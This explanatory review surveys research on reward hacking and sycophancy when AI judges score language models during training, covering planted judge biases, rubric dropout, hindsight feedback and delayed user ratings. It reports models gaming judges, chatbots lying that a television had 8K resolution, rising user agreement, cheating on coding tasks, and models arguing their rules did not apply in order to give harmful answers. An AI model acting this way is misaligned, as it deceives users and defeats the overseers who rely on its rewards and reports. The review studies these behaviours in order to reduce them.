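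Additive biases are easier to study when researchers plant them on purpose. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a test environment called CHERRL to do this. One judge gives each answer a clean score against a rubric. A second judge looks only for a chosen feature. The reward is the clean score, plus 0.5 if the feature is present. This is $r = q + bf$ from the earlier derivation with $b = 0.5$, so the researchers can track quality and bias separately.

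Wang and colleagues planted four biases, one at a time, in favour of particular words, blessings, self-praise within the answer, or a fixed layout. A policy with 4 billion parameters trained on either instructions with detailed requirements or health questions. In six of the eight combinations of bias and task, the reward kept climbing while the clean score stalled or dropped. The policy never adopted blessings in the instruction tasks or the fixed layout in the health questions. Wang and colleagues suspect that it rarely produced those features in those tasks at the start, which would fit the account based on exposure.

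The time it took ranged from 68 to 478 steps. To explain the variation, the researchers compared the odds of finding the feature in successful and unsuccessful answers during the first 60 steps. A ratio of 1 between these odds means the feature is unrelated to success.

| Tasks | Feature rewarded | Odds ratio | Step when hacking began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health questions | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 |
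| Health questions | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Health questions | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instructions | Fixed layout | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

Features that accompanied good answers spread early, probably because training reinforced both together. Six runs are few, but the pattern is worrying for two natural biases, toward length and toward agreement with the user. Thorough answers tend to be longer and users are often right, so both features often accompany good answers. If natural biases behave like the planted ones, a policy should learn these two quickly.

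Self-praise took the longest to appear and did the most damage. On a separate test of following instructions, the model trained without a planted bias scored 33.3, while the one trained with the self-praise bonus fell from 31.7 to 23.7. On the health benchmark, the first scored 47.4 and the second fell from 42.8 to 36.1. A developer who tested the self-praise judge for 400 steps would have seen nothing wrong. Arena-Hard would not have revealed the problem either, because the self-praising model from the instruction tasks scored 10.5 on it, higher than the 8.5 scored by the model without a planted bias.

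The planted bonus was large, however. The researchers counted a clean score above 0.5 as success, so the feature alone added as much as raising the clean score from 0 to that threshold. Bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0 gave the same ordering, but neither is small. CHERRL is therefore good evidence about which biases a policy finds first, but weaker evidence about whether a slight bias does noticeable harm.

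### Slowing the decline

Blocking known exploits one by one does little to stop hacking. When Lyu and colleagues added a rule that rejected the kind of answer a policy had exploited first, the policy began exploiting another kind only 10 or 20 steps later than it had begun hacking without the rule. Monitoring for hacking works better. In the CHERRL runs, an AI agent that saw only the prompts, rubrics, answers and total scores located the start of hacking to within 20 steps on average, although it was 82 steps late in one run.

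A third option is to make the reward harder to game. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) first measured the gaming on medical and science questions. GPT-4o-mini, the training judge, applied the rubrics, and every 20 steps Claude Sonnet 4.6, the reference judge, graded the policy's answers on separate benchmarks. On the medical benchmark, the reference judge's score for an 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. On the science benchmark, the reference judge's score fell from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600. This matches the rising exploitation rates that Mahmoud and colleagues found with the same weak judge.

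The remedy is to leave out a new random part of the rubric at every training step. The judge scores all answers to the same prompt on the same remaining criteria, so the comparison within a group stays fair. A trick that satisfies only one criterion gets no reward when that criterion is left out.

Suppose two answers each lead their group by 6 points, one because of a single criterion worth 6 points and the other because of six criteria worth 1 point each. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being left out, both leads average 3 points, but the first is always 0 or 6, while the second is usually between 2 and 4. The training signal is therefore noisier for the answer that depends on one criterion, which should slow the policy's progress towards such answers. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not an established explanation.

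The table gives the reference judge's average score between steps 400 and 600, after the decline has set in.

| Policy and questions | Full rubric | About 30% left out | About 50% left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medical | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8B, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B, medical | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4B, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B, medical | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7B, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

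The gains reach 3 points on medical questions and 7 on science questions, and judging takes no extra compute. Leaving out 60% of the criteria was slightly worse than using the full rubric. The advantage of leaving out 50% lasted when the researchers extended the 8B runs to two full passes through the data.

Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria all reward a tidy layout and each has an independent 50% chance of being left out, at least one remains seven times in eight. A variant called Block Dropout leaves out similar criteria as a group, and it raised the reference judge's scores a little further at every model size and in both subjects.

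Even so, most of the decline remained. The 8B science policy still lost 16.4 points from its peak with half the criteria missing, compared with 21.5 points with the full rubric. The peaks were about the same with and without dropout. A developer who can afford a reference judge, which cost about 20 times as much here, would do better to stop training near the peak. Each condition had only one run. The method can't correct a judge that is too generous on every criterion, because the remaining criteria will have the same error. It also can't add a criterion that the rubric never had, such as one about the café's rent.

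### When preference training changes little

All these experiments used reinforcement learning, often for hundreds of steps after quality peaked. The best evidence that a judge's errors may have only a small effect comes from models that developers released. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026), a study from Yale and Duke, measured sycophancy after each stage of training in three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The models' developers had published the intermediate versions as well as the final ones.

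The study's three tests measure how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, how often it sides with an opinion the user has stated, and how much it validates users, or avoids challenging them, when they ask for personal advice. Each cell below gives the percentage before and after preference training.

| Test | SmolLM3 | Olmo 3 | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer | 53.4 → 48.0 | 60.5 → 63.8 | 50.9 → 45.1 |
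| Sides with the user's opinion | 91.8 → 91.8 | 79.6 → 81.8 | 84.8 → 92.0 |
| Validates or fails to challenge | 76.6 → 74.2 | 83.9 → 87.9 | 74.5 → 73.7 |

Supervised fine-tuning alone gave every model at least 92% of the score it had after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. Across all nine, the average increase was 0.3 points.

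Yang and colleagues take this as evidence against blaming human preferences, and they describe preference training as learning from pairs that people have labelled. But the developers' reports describe other sources of labels for these three models. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes two kinds of preference data. In one, a large model's answer counts as better than a much smaller model's, without anyone comparing them. In the other, a GPT model judged the answers. The report also says that the earlier Tülu 3 pipeline used GPT-4o as its judge. Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025) says that its developers combined the Tülu 3 preference set with new pairs in which an answer from Qwen3-32B counts as better than one from Qwen3-0.6B.

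So AI judges or a rule about model size supplied the preference labels for all three, which makes the study more relevant to AI judges, and much less relevant to human raters, than its title suggests. Tülu 3 is the clearest case because its labels came from an AI judge, not the size rule. Preference training made it 5.8 points less likely to abandon a correct answer but 7.2 points more likely to side with the user's opinion.

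The 92% figure understates that last change. A model that ignored the user's opinion would side with it about half the time, so only the part of the score above 50% reflects sycophancy. Before preference training, Tülu 3 already had 83% of the excess over 50% that it had afterward. Its odds of agreeing roughly doubled during preference training, from 5.6 to 11.5. In the earlier derivation, a $b/\beta$ of about 0.7 would have the same effect.

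The method of training also limits how much a judge's errors could grow. All three models learned through direct preference optimisation (DPO) or a close variant of it, which needs no separate reward model. As Hugging Face's report explains, DPO treats the change in an answer's probability since the start of training as its score. If $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the starting model, the predicted chance that A is the preferred answer is

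$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\left[\ln\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)} - \ln\frac{\pi(B)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\right]}}$$

If training doubles the probability of A and halves that of B, the bracket equals $\ln 4$, and with $\beta = 1$ the predicted chance is 80%. Training adjusts the policy until such predictions fit the labels. The pairs exist before training starts, and no judge scores the policy's new answers. A policy can therefore learn a bias that is already in the labels, but unlike the Llama policy in the Meta and Yale study, it can't use a judge's scores to find new answers that fool the judge.

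Among the stages after supervised fine-tuning, the largest increase came in Olmo 3's final stage of reinforcement learning, after preference training. The model's rate of siding with the user's opinion rose from 81.8% to 93.5%, more than tripling the odds. Rewards at this stage come largely from programs that check answers. *Olmo 3* mentions an AI judge's reward for chat answers in the reinforcement learning of the reasoning version, but Yang and colleagues tested the version without reasoning, so their results can't show whether a judge contributed to the increase. In the Meta experiment with value rubrics, an AI judge provided the whole reward, and the effect on inappropriate agreement was still growing after 1,000 steps.

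Sycophancy that is present after supervised fine-tuning may still come from preference training, because much of the fine-tuning data consists of answers written by leading companies' models that had already gone through it. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't trace this influence. For all three models, they found that an internal pattern of activity associated with sycophantic answers was slightly stronger in the preferred answers than in the rejected ones. But the models saw between 7 and 43 times as many examples during fine-tuning as during preference training, with about the same average strength of the pattern. If those examples taught a model to praise every business plan, feedback from a better judge at the next stage would first have to undo that habit.

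## Whether a judge can be made to reward later benefit over immediate approval

A model that praises every business plan would lose the habit only if feedback penalised answers that the café owner enjoys reading. The owner is unlikely to rate those answers poorly on the day. An AI judge might, if developers show it something the owner hasn't seen yet, such as how the café is doing a year into the lease.

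### Feedback after the outcome

Liang, Hu and colleagues introduced hindsight simulation in *RLHS* (2025) as a way to reward later benefit over immediate approval. They point out that the value of advice depends on what happens once the user acts on it. A rating given at the end of a conversation therefore depends partly on a prediction of that outcome, which the advice itself can distort. For example, a chatbot that makes a bad purchase sound good gets a higher rating but leaves the customer worse off.

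Their procedure has four steps:

1. A chatbot advises a customer who has to choose a product.
2. A language model playing the customer decides what to buy, if anything.
3. A model simulates the outcome, for instance whether the new television has the feature the customer needed.
4. The simulated customer, who now knows the outcome, says which of two shops gave the better service. That label goes into ordinary preference training.

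Immediate feedback skips the third step. In slightly simplified notation, the two kinds of feedback estimate

$$V_{\text{immediate}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b}\,[U(s)] \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P}\,[U(s)]$$

Here $s$ is the state of the world, such as what the television can do, and $U(s)$ is how well the customer's choice turns out in that state. What the chatbot said affects the customer's beliefs $b$ but not the simulator's beliefs $P$, as long as developers keep the conversation out of the simulator's prompt.

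Suppose a customer needs an 8K television and the shop has none. An honest chatbot says so, and the customer buys nothing, which is worth 0. A dishonest chatbot claims that one model has 8K, and the customer, 95% sure this is true, buys it. If a suitable purchase is worth 1 and an unsuitable one −1, the purchase looks worth 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 at the time, so immediate feedback favours the lie. Once the customer learns that the television lacks 8K, the purchase is worth −1, and the honest answer scores higher. It still does if the simulated outcome is wrong at random 20% of the time, because the lie then averages −0.6.

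### The shopping experiment

Liang and colleagues tested this with invented products. Each customer chose among three products that differed in price and eight features, some of them unspecified. The chatbot could see all the details, but the customer had to ask for them. The chatbots were Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. A much larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, played the customer, simulated the outcomes and gave the feedback.

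The paper calls the version with immediate feedback RLHF, but the same AI judge supplied all the training labels for both versions. The experiment therefore compares the effects of giving that judge different information before it chose.

A customer who bought nothing got a utility of 0, and one whose purchase lacked the required feature got −1. Otherwise, utility was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. A customer who paid $1,860 when the cheapest suitable television cost $1,438 would get 0.77. The table shows results for Llama 2 7B, with the simulated customer's satisfaction rescaled from −1 to 1. PPO is a reinforcement learning method that, like GRPO, scores new answers as the policy writes them.

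| Training method | Feedback | Satisfaction | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | Hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training while utility fell. An average utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of customers bought something that lacked the feature they needed. In one conversation, the chatbot recommended the cheapest television and said it had 8K resolution, although its resolution was unspecified. Utility fell more under PPO than under DPO, which learns only from preference pairs made in advance.

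The researchers then had 200 people use chatbots they had trained from Llama 3 8B with DPO. Each person received a shopping requirement, asked scripted questions, decided whether to buy and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and they could return it. Finally, everyone rated the service again.

| Measure | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained on hindsight feedback |
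|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, from returns | 64% | 23% |

Before people knew the outcome, they rated the two chatbots almost equally, so their ratings would have given a developer little reason to prefer the one that gave better advice. This is the clearest evidence so far that AI feedback can follow benefit where users' immediate ratings don't. However, the participants were shopping to meet a requirement the researchers assigned, and didn't spend their own money.

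### What the simulation has to get right

The experiment doesn't separate the effect of hindsight from the effect of fact-checking. The judge giving immediate feedback saw only the conversation, so it couldn't know that the chatbot had lied about a television. An ordinary judge with access to the product details might have caught the lie without simulating a purchase, but Liang and colleagues did not report that comparison.

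The outcomes were also unusually easy to simulate, because the product details determined whether a purchase was suitable. For the café owner, the simulator would have to forecast customers, costs and competitors over several years. Some inaccuracy is tolerable. When the chatbot's own 7-billion-parameter model replaced the larger one as the simulator, utility under PPO was 0.12 instead of 0.18. Liang and colleagues argue that the policy has no incentive to distort a simulator that is never given the policy's answers. But a simulator that consistently overestimated cafés' chances of success would still reward praise for bad plans.

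They also prove a result about how far ahead the judge needs to look. Suppose each step into the future counts $\gamma$ times as much as the one before, and the value of a step can vary by at most $R$. A judge that sees $N$ steps can then misjudge the difference in utility between two policies by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1} R}{1-\gamma}$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $R = 1$, the total discounted reward is at most 10. The error can be as large as 3.1 if the judge is shown 10 steps, but only 0.05 if it is shown 50. This bound covers what happens after the simulation stops but not mistakes within it, which are likely to become more common the further ahead the simulation runs.

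Liang and colleagues compared their simulated customer with people in ten scenarios, with 30 people in each. It chose the same shop as the majority in all ten, and its actions matched people's 95% of the time. But ten scenarios is a small test. A judge that matched the majority only three times in four would still match it in all ten about 6% of the time.

Training on shopping conversations had some effect beyond that setting. On a general test of false statements, Llama 3 8B's average accuracy rose from 44% to 50% after hindsight feedback and fell to 43% after immediate feedback. But training a model not to lie about products seems to do little to reduce its sycophancy. The model's answers shifted with the user's stated preferences 68.5% of the time before training, 66.7% after hindsight feedback and 70.0% after immediate feedback.

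### Personal questions with no outcome to look up

A simulator has even less information when someone asks whether to quit a job or leave a partner, because a good outcome depends on what that person values. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) studied people who ask models to settle such questions for them. They call an answer "oracular" if it supplies the interpretation, decision or script itself. If a user asks about doing a PhD, telling them to do it is oracular, but describing what PhD programmes involve or helping them think it through is not.

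Fifty-two people gave the researchers an analysis of their chat histories, covering about 140,000 messages. After seeing how they used AI, 23 said they used it more than they would like. When asked how a model should handle personal questions, 24 wanted an equal balance between being told what to do and getting help to reach their own conclusion, 22 leaned towards getting help, and six leaned towards being told. The participants were all regular users who already asked chatbots personal questions, so other people may feel differently.

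Cheng and colleagues then tried to train models to give oracular answers less often. They took 6,821 training prompts that had originally received oracular answers and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a less oracular alternative to each answer. DPO training always treated the new answer as the better one. A language model had helped identify the oracular answers, but no judge assessed which answer in a pair would benefit the user more.

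The training made four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters noticeably less oracular. ArmoRM, a public reward model, gave the lowest quality scores to the models that had changed most. Training these models further against ArmoRM would probably undo some of the change.

Next, 198 people each compared ten pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair from an original model and the other from its retrained version. Half the participants chose the answer they preferred, and they picked the retrained model's answer 46% of the time. The other half had to imagine that they wanted to reason about the situation themselves and develop their own interpretation, and they picked the retrained model's answer 53% of the time.

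Cheng and colleagues interpret this as a conflict between short-term and long-term preferences. The result points in that direction, but the effect is small, especially since the second question described the goal the retrained answers were meant to serve. The 53% is also only just distinguishable from an even split ($p = 0.048$), and the test does not account for each person making ten choices. The study measured which answer people thought would help them reason for themselves, but did not test whether it did.

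Models gave far fewer oracular answers when the prompt said that the user wanted to work the matter out personally, and this simpler intervention worked about as well as retraining. Asking models to infer the user's long-term goals had no significant effect. When given three possible goals to choose from, commercial models assumed that the user wanted a fast answer in 49–58% of cases. The models in these tests were answering users rather than judging responses, but the results suggest that a judge's principles should name a specific goal, since a general instruction to consider the user's long-term interests may change little.

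### Giving each behaviour its own weight

Even a judge with specific goals has to balance them against each other, and a constitution rarely specifies how. Gaebler and colleagues designed their method to make this balance explicit. Their penalty for sycophancy made models less sensitive to users' stated opinions.

The researchers had Claude Opus 4.7 turn Claude's constitution into 329 separately scored items, which they revised over several passes. Each item describes one behaviour, and a higher score always means more of it, so excessively harsh feedback and excessively soft feedback are separate items. The experiments used the 89 items that varied enough between answers or that the researchers wanted to adjust. An answer's reward is the weighted sum of its scores. The researchers started from the weights they had estimated for each model, changed selected ones, and retrained the models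 as they had for the sycophancy penalty.

In an invented example, warm praise for the café owner scores 5 for encouragement and 1 for candour, while the answer about the rent scores 3 and 5. The praise wins only if encouragement has more than twice the weight of candour. A developer can read and change that ratio here, whereas nobody can see it when a judge gives a single overall grade.

Changing the weights mostly worked as intended. When Gaebler and colleagues raised the reward for conservative arguments and lowered it for liberal ones by the same amount, all three models moved to the right, including on topics left out of training. Adjusting these weights moved the models across about as wide a political range as existing models cover. In another experiment, they used requests where the more helpful answer was also the less safe one. Raising the weight on helpfulness made the answers do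 more of what the user asked and enable more harm. The political weights had little effect on this trade-off, and the helpfulness weight had little effect on political leaning, although raising it made some models' answers more liberal.

The helpfulness experiment concerns the conflict between following instructions and avoiding harm. The sycophancy penalty comes closer to separating approval from benefit, but no item records what later happened to a user. The weights can only favour behaviour that a grader can detect in the conversation, and the developer must still choose the ratio.

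The method may also make users' ratings safer to learn from. Gaebler and colleagues deliberately biased a set of preference labels towards gender stereotypes in job recommendations. Ordinary reward models passed the bias on to the policies, while rewards built from the items passed on very little. One item penalised treating people differently by gender, but none measured which gender's stereotype an answer matched, so the reward could hardly learn the preference. In another version, the researchers prevented undesirable behaviours from receiving a positive weight. A developer could similarly fit weights to users' ratings while preventing sycophancy from receiving a positive weight, though other items that tend to accompany flattery, such as warmth, might still reward it to some extent.

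### When another reward pulls the other way

Training can combine several rewards, as when OpenAI added users' clicks to its other rewards for GPT-4o, so a judge that rewards later benefit may supply only part of the training signal. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tested what happens when another part of the reward contradicts a constitution.

Researchers first trained GPT-OSS 20B to follow short constitutions, whose rules included not causing harm and not gaming evaluations. The last stage of this training was reinforcement learning, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 judging responses against the constitution. They then ran more reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for answering dangerous requests disguised as maths problems.

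In one version, a helpfulness judge, which favours complete and compliant answers, scored both the disguised requests and the ordinary ones. In the other, the constitution judge replaced it on some of the ordinary requests. The constitution judge never scored answers to the disguised requests, so harmful answers to them still earned a reward in both versions.

The results measure how often another AI judge rated a model's answers to new disguised requests as seriously harmful. They don't measure how much users benefited. For the original model, which had no training on a constitution, the rate rose from 8% to 82% in 60 steps. Under the helpfulness judge, the models trained on a constitution reached 60% by step 60 and roughly matched the original model by step 120. When the constitution judge scored some of the other prompts, they reached 65% by step 120.

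The constitution judge therefore slowed the change but didn't stop it. The rule against harm may not explain why the earlier training helped, because a model trained without that rule resisted about as much. The models trained on constitutions argued in 92% of their harmful answers that their rules didn't apply, for instance because a shiv is "just a small weapon". The original model did this in 34% of its harmful answers after the same reinforcement learning.

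Khursheed and colleagues describe this training as very contrived, because they rewarded the harmful behaviour directly and put the disguise on half of each batch. They found something similar in a more realistic setting, where models could pass coding tasks by cheating. Adding questions scored by the constitution judge, which made up about a quarter of each training step, did not reduce the cheating. A developer who uses a constitution judge for some conversations and users' clicks for others shouldn't assume that the judge's standard will carry over to the conversations scored by clicks.

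### Whose idea of benefit

Suppose the café owner already knows about the rent, has savings, and would rather try and fail than never open a café. A judge that rewards warnings could train a model to keep lecturing this owner about a decision the owner is entitled to make. The judge's standard for a good life comes from its training and the developer's principles, neither of which the owner chose.

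A user's displeasure would usually reveal such a mistake, but this judge is supposed to discount displeasure when the truth is unwelcome. It can't easily tell whether the advice a user dislikes is good or bad.

Users' ratings are also an imperfect guide to what users want. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that people often make up a preference on the spot or answer without having one. In ratings of how harmful prompts were, excluding the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts. This weakens the case for treating each rating as what the user wants, but it doesn't give a judge the authority to decide for users.

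In another paper titled *Position* (2026), Anderson, Kumar and colleagues reply more directly to the charge of paternalism. They propose that chatbot companies offer an optional mode that aims at long-term well-being. Users would choose whether the model acts as a concierge that does what they ask, a collaborator that thinks with them, or a coach that challenges them. When the model disagreed, it would briefly give a reason based on the user's stated goals or the evidence, and the user could overrule it.

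Developers could write this into a judge's principles, and Claude's constitution already tells the model to respect people's right to make their own decisions. For the café owner, a judge could reward an answer that warns about the rent once, relates it to the owner's goals, and then helps with the lease if the owner wants to go ahead. It could penalise an answer that repeats the warning after the owner has decided. If the owner has chosen a coach, criticism is part of what they asked for, so following the instruction no longer conflicts with benefiting them.

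Anderson and colleagues acknowledge this doesn't remove all paternalism, because default settings and labels still steer people's choices. An optional mode may also miss the users who would benefit most, since someone who enjoys constant agreement has little reason to switch it off. They argue for the proposal but did not train a model on it.

A judge that rewarded disagreement for its own sake could make people rely on the model more. Cheng and colleagues reanalysed a three-week experiment in which 1,015 people talked to a chatbot that was sycophantic, challenging or balanced. Users asked the chatbot to judge or decide for them in 5.4% of messages when it was sycophantic, 5.5% when it was challenging and 4.4% when it was balanced.

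### Measuring what happens later

Finding out which answers helped would require asking people later, and companies seldom do. Anderson and colleagues note that companies rarely observe whether a conversation changed what someone did or solved the problem. Follow-up takes effort and raises privacy concerns, and a result weeks later is hard to trace to a particular answer.

A single answer may also look harmless on its own. If someone worries that a romantic interest hasn't replied, "They're probably just busy" is a reasonable answer once. Repeated for weeks, it can help them put off facing the situation honestly, and rating each answer separately would not reveal the problem. Anderson and colleagues suggest training a model to predict how a whole conversation will turn out, or comparing complete conversations by how much people later regretted them. Both methods need some record of real outcomes.

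*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Sproul and colleagues, 2026) provides a little of this evidence. Eight people used a browser extension for two weeks and rated their conversations with chatbots. When a related email later appeared in their inbox, the extension asked them to rate the conversation again. They re-rated 71 of 182 conversations, after an average of 44 hours.

Trust fell in 32 of the 71 cases and rose in 8. One participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described, then learned that the employer had repealed it. Of the five qualities rated, only trust changed by a statistically significant amount ($p = 0.045$). If nothing had changed and the five tests were independent, at least one would reach that level about a fifth of the time. Most of the conversations concerned homework, and a related email doesn't show that the person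 had acted on the advice. The later scores are also still ratings, better informed than the first ones but not direct measures of benefit.

Collecting delayed ratings on a larger scale looks feasible. At the same rate, about 1,130 people could provide 10,000 in two weeks, as many as the simulated comparisons that Liang and colleagues used to train each chatbot on a task. The study paid participants at most $100 each, so paying that many people would cost at most about $113,000. Privacy may be a bigger obstacle than cost, because the extension has to read people's chats and email to time its requests for ratings.
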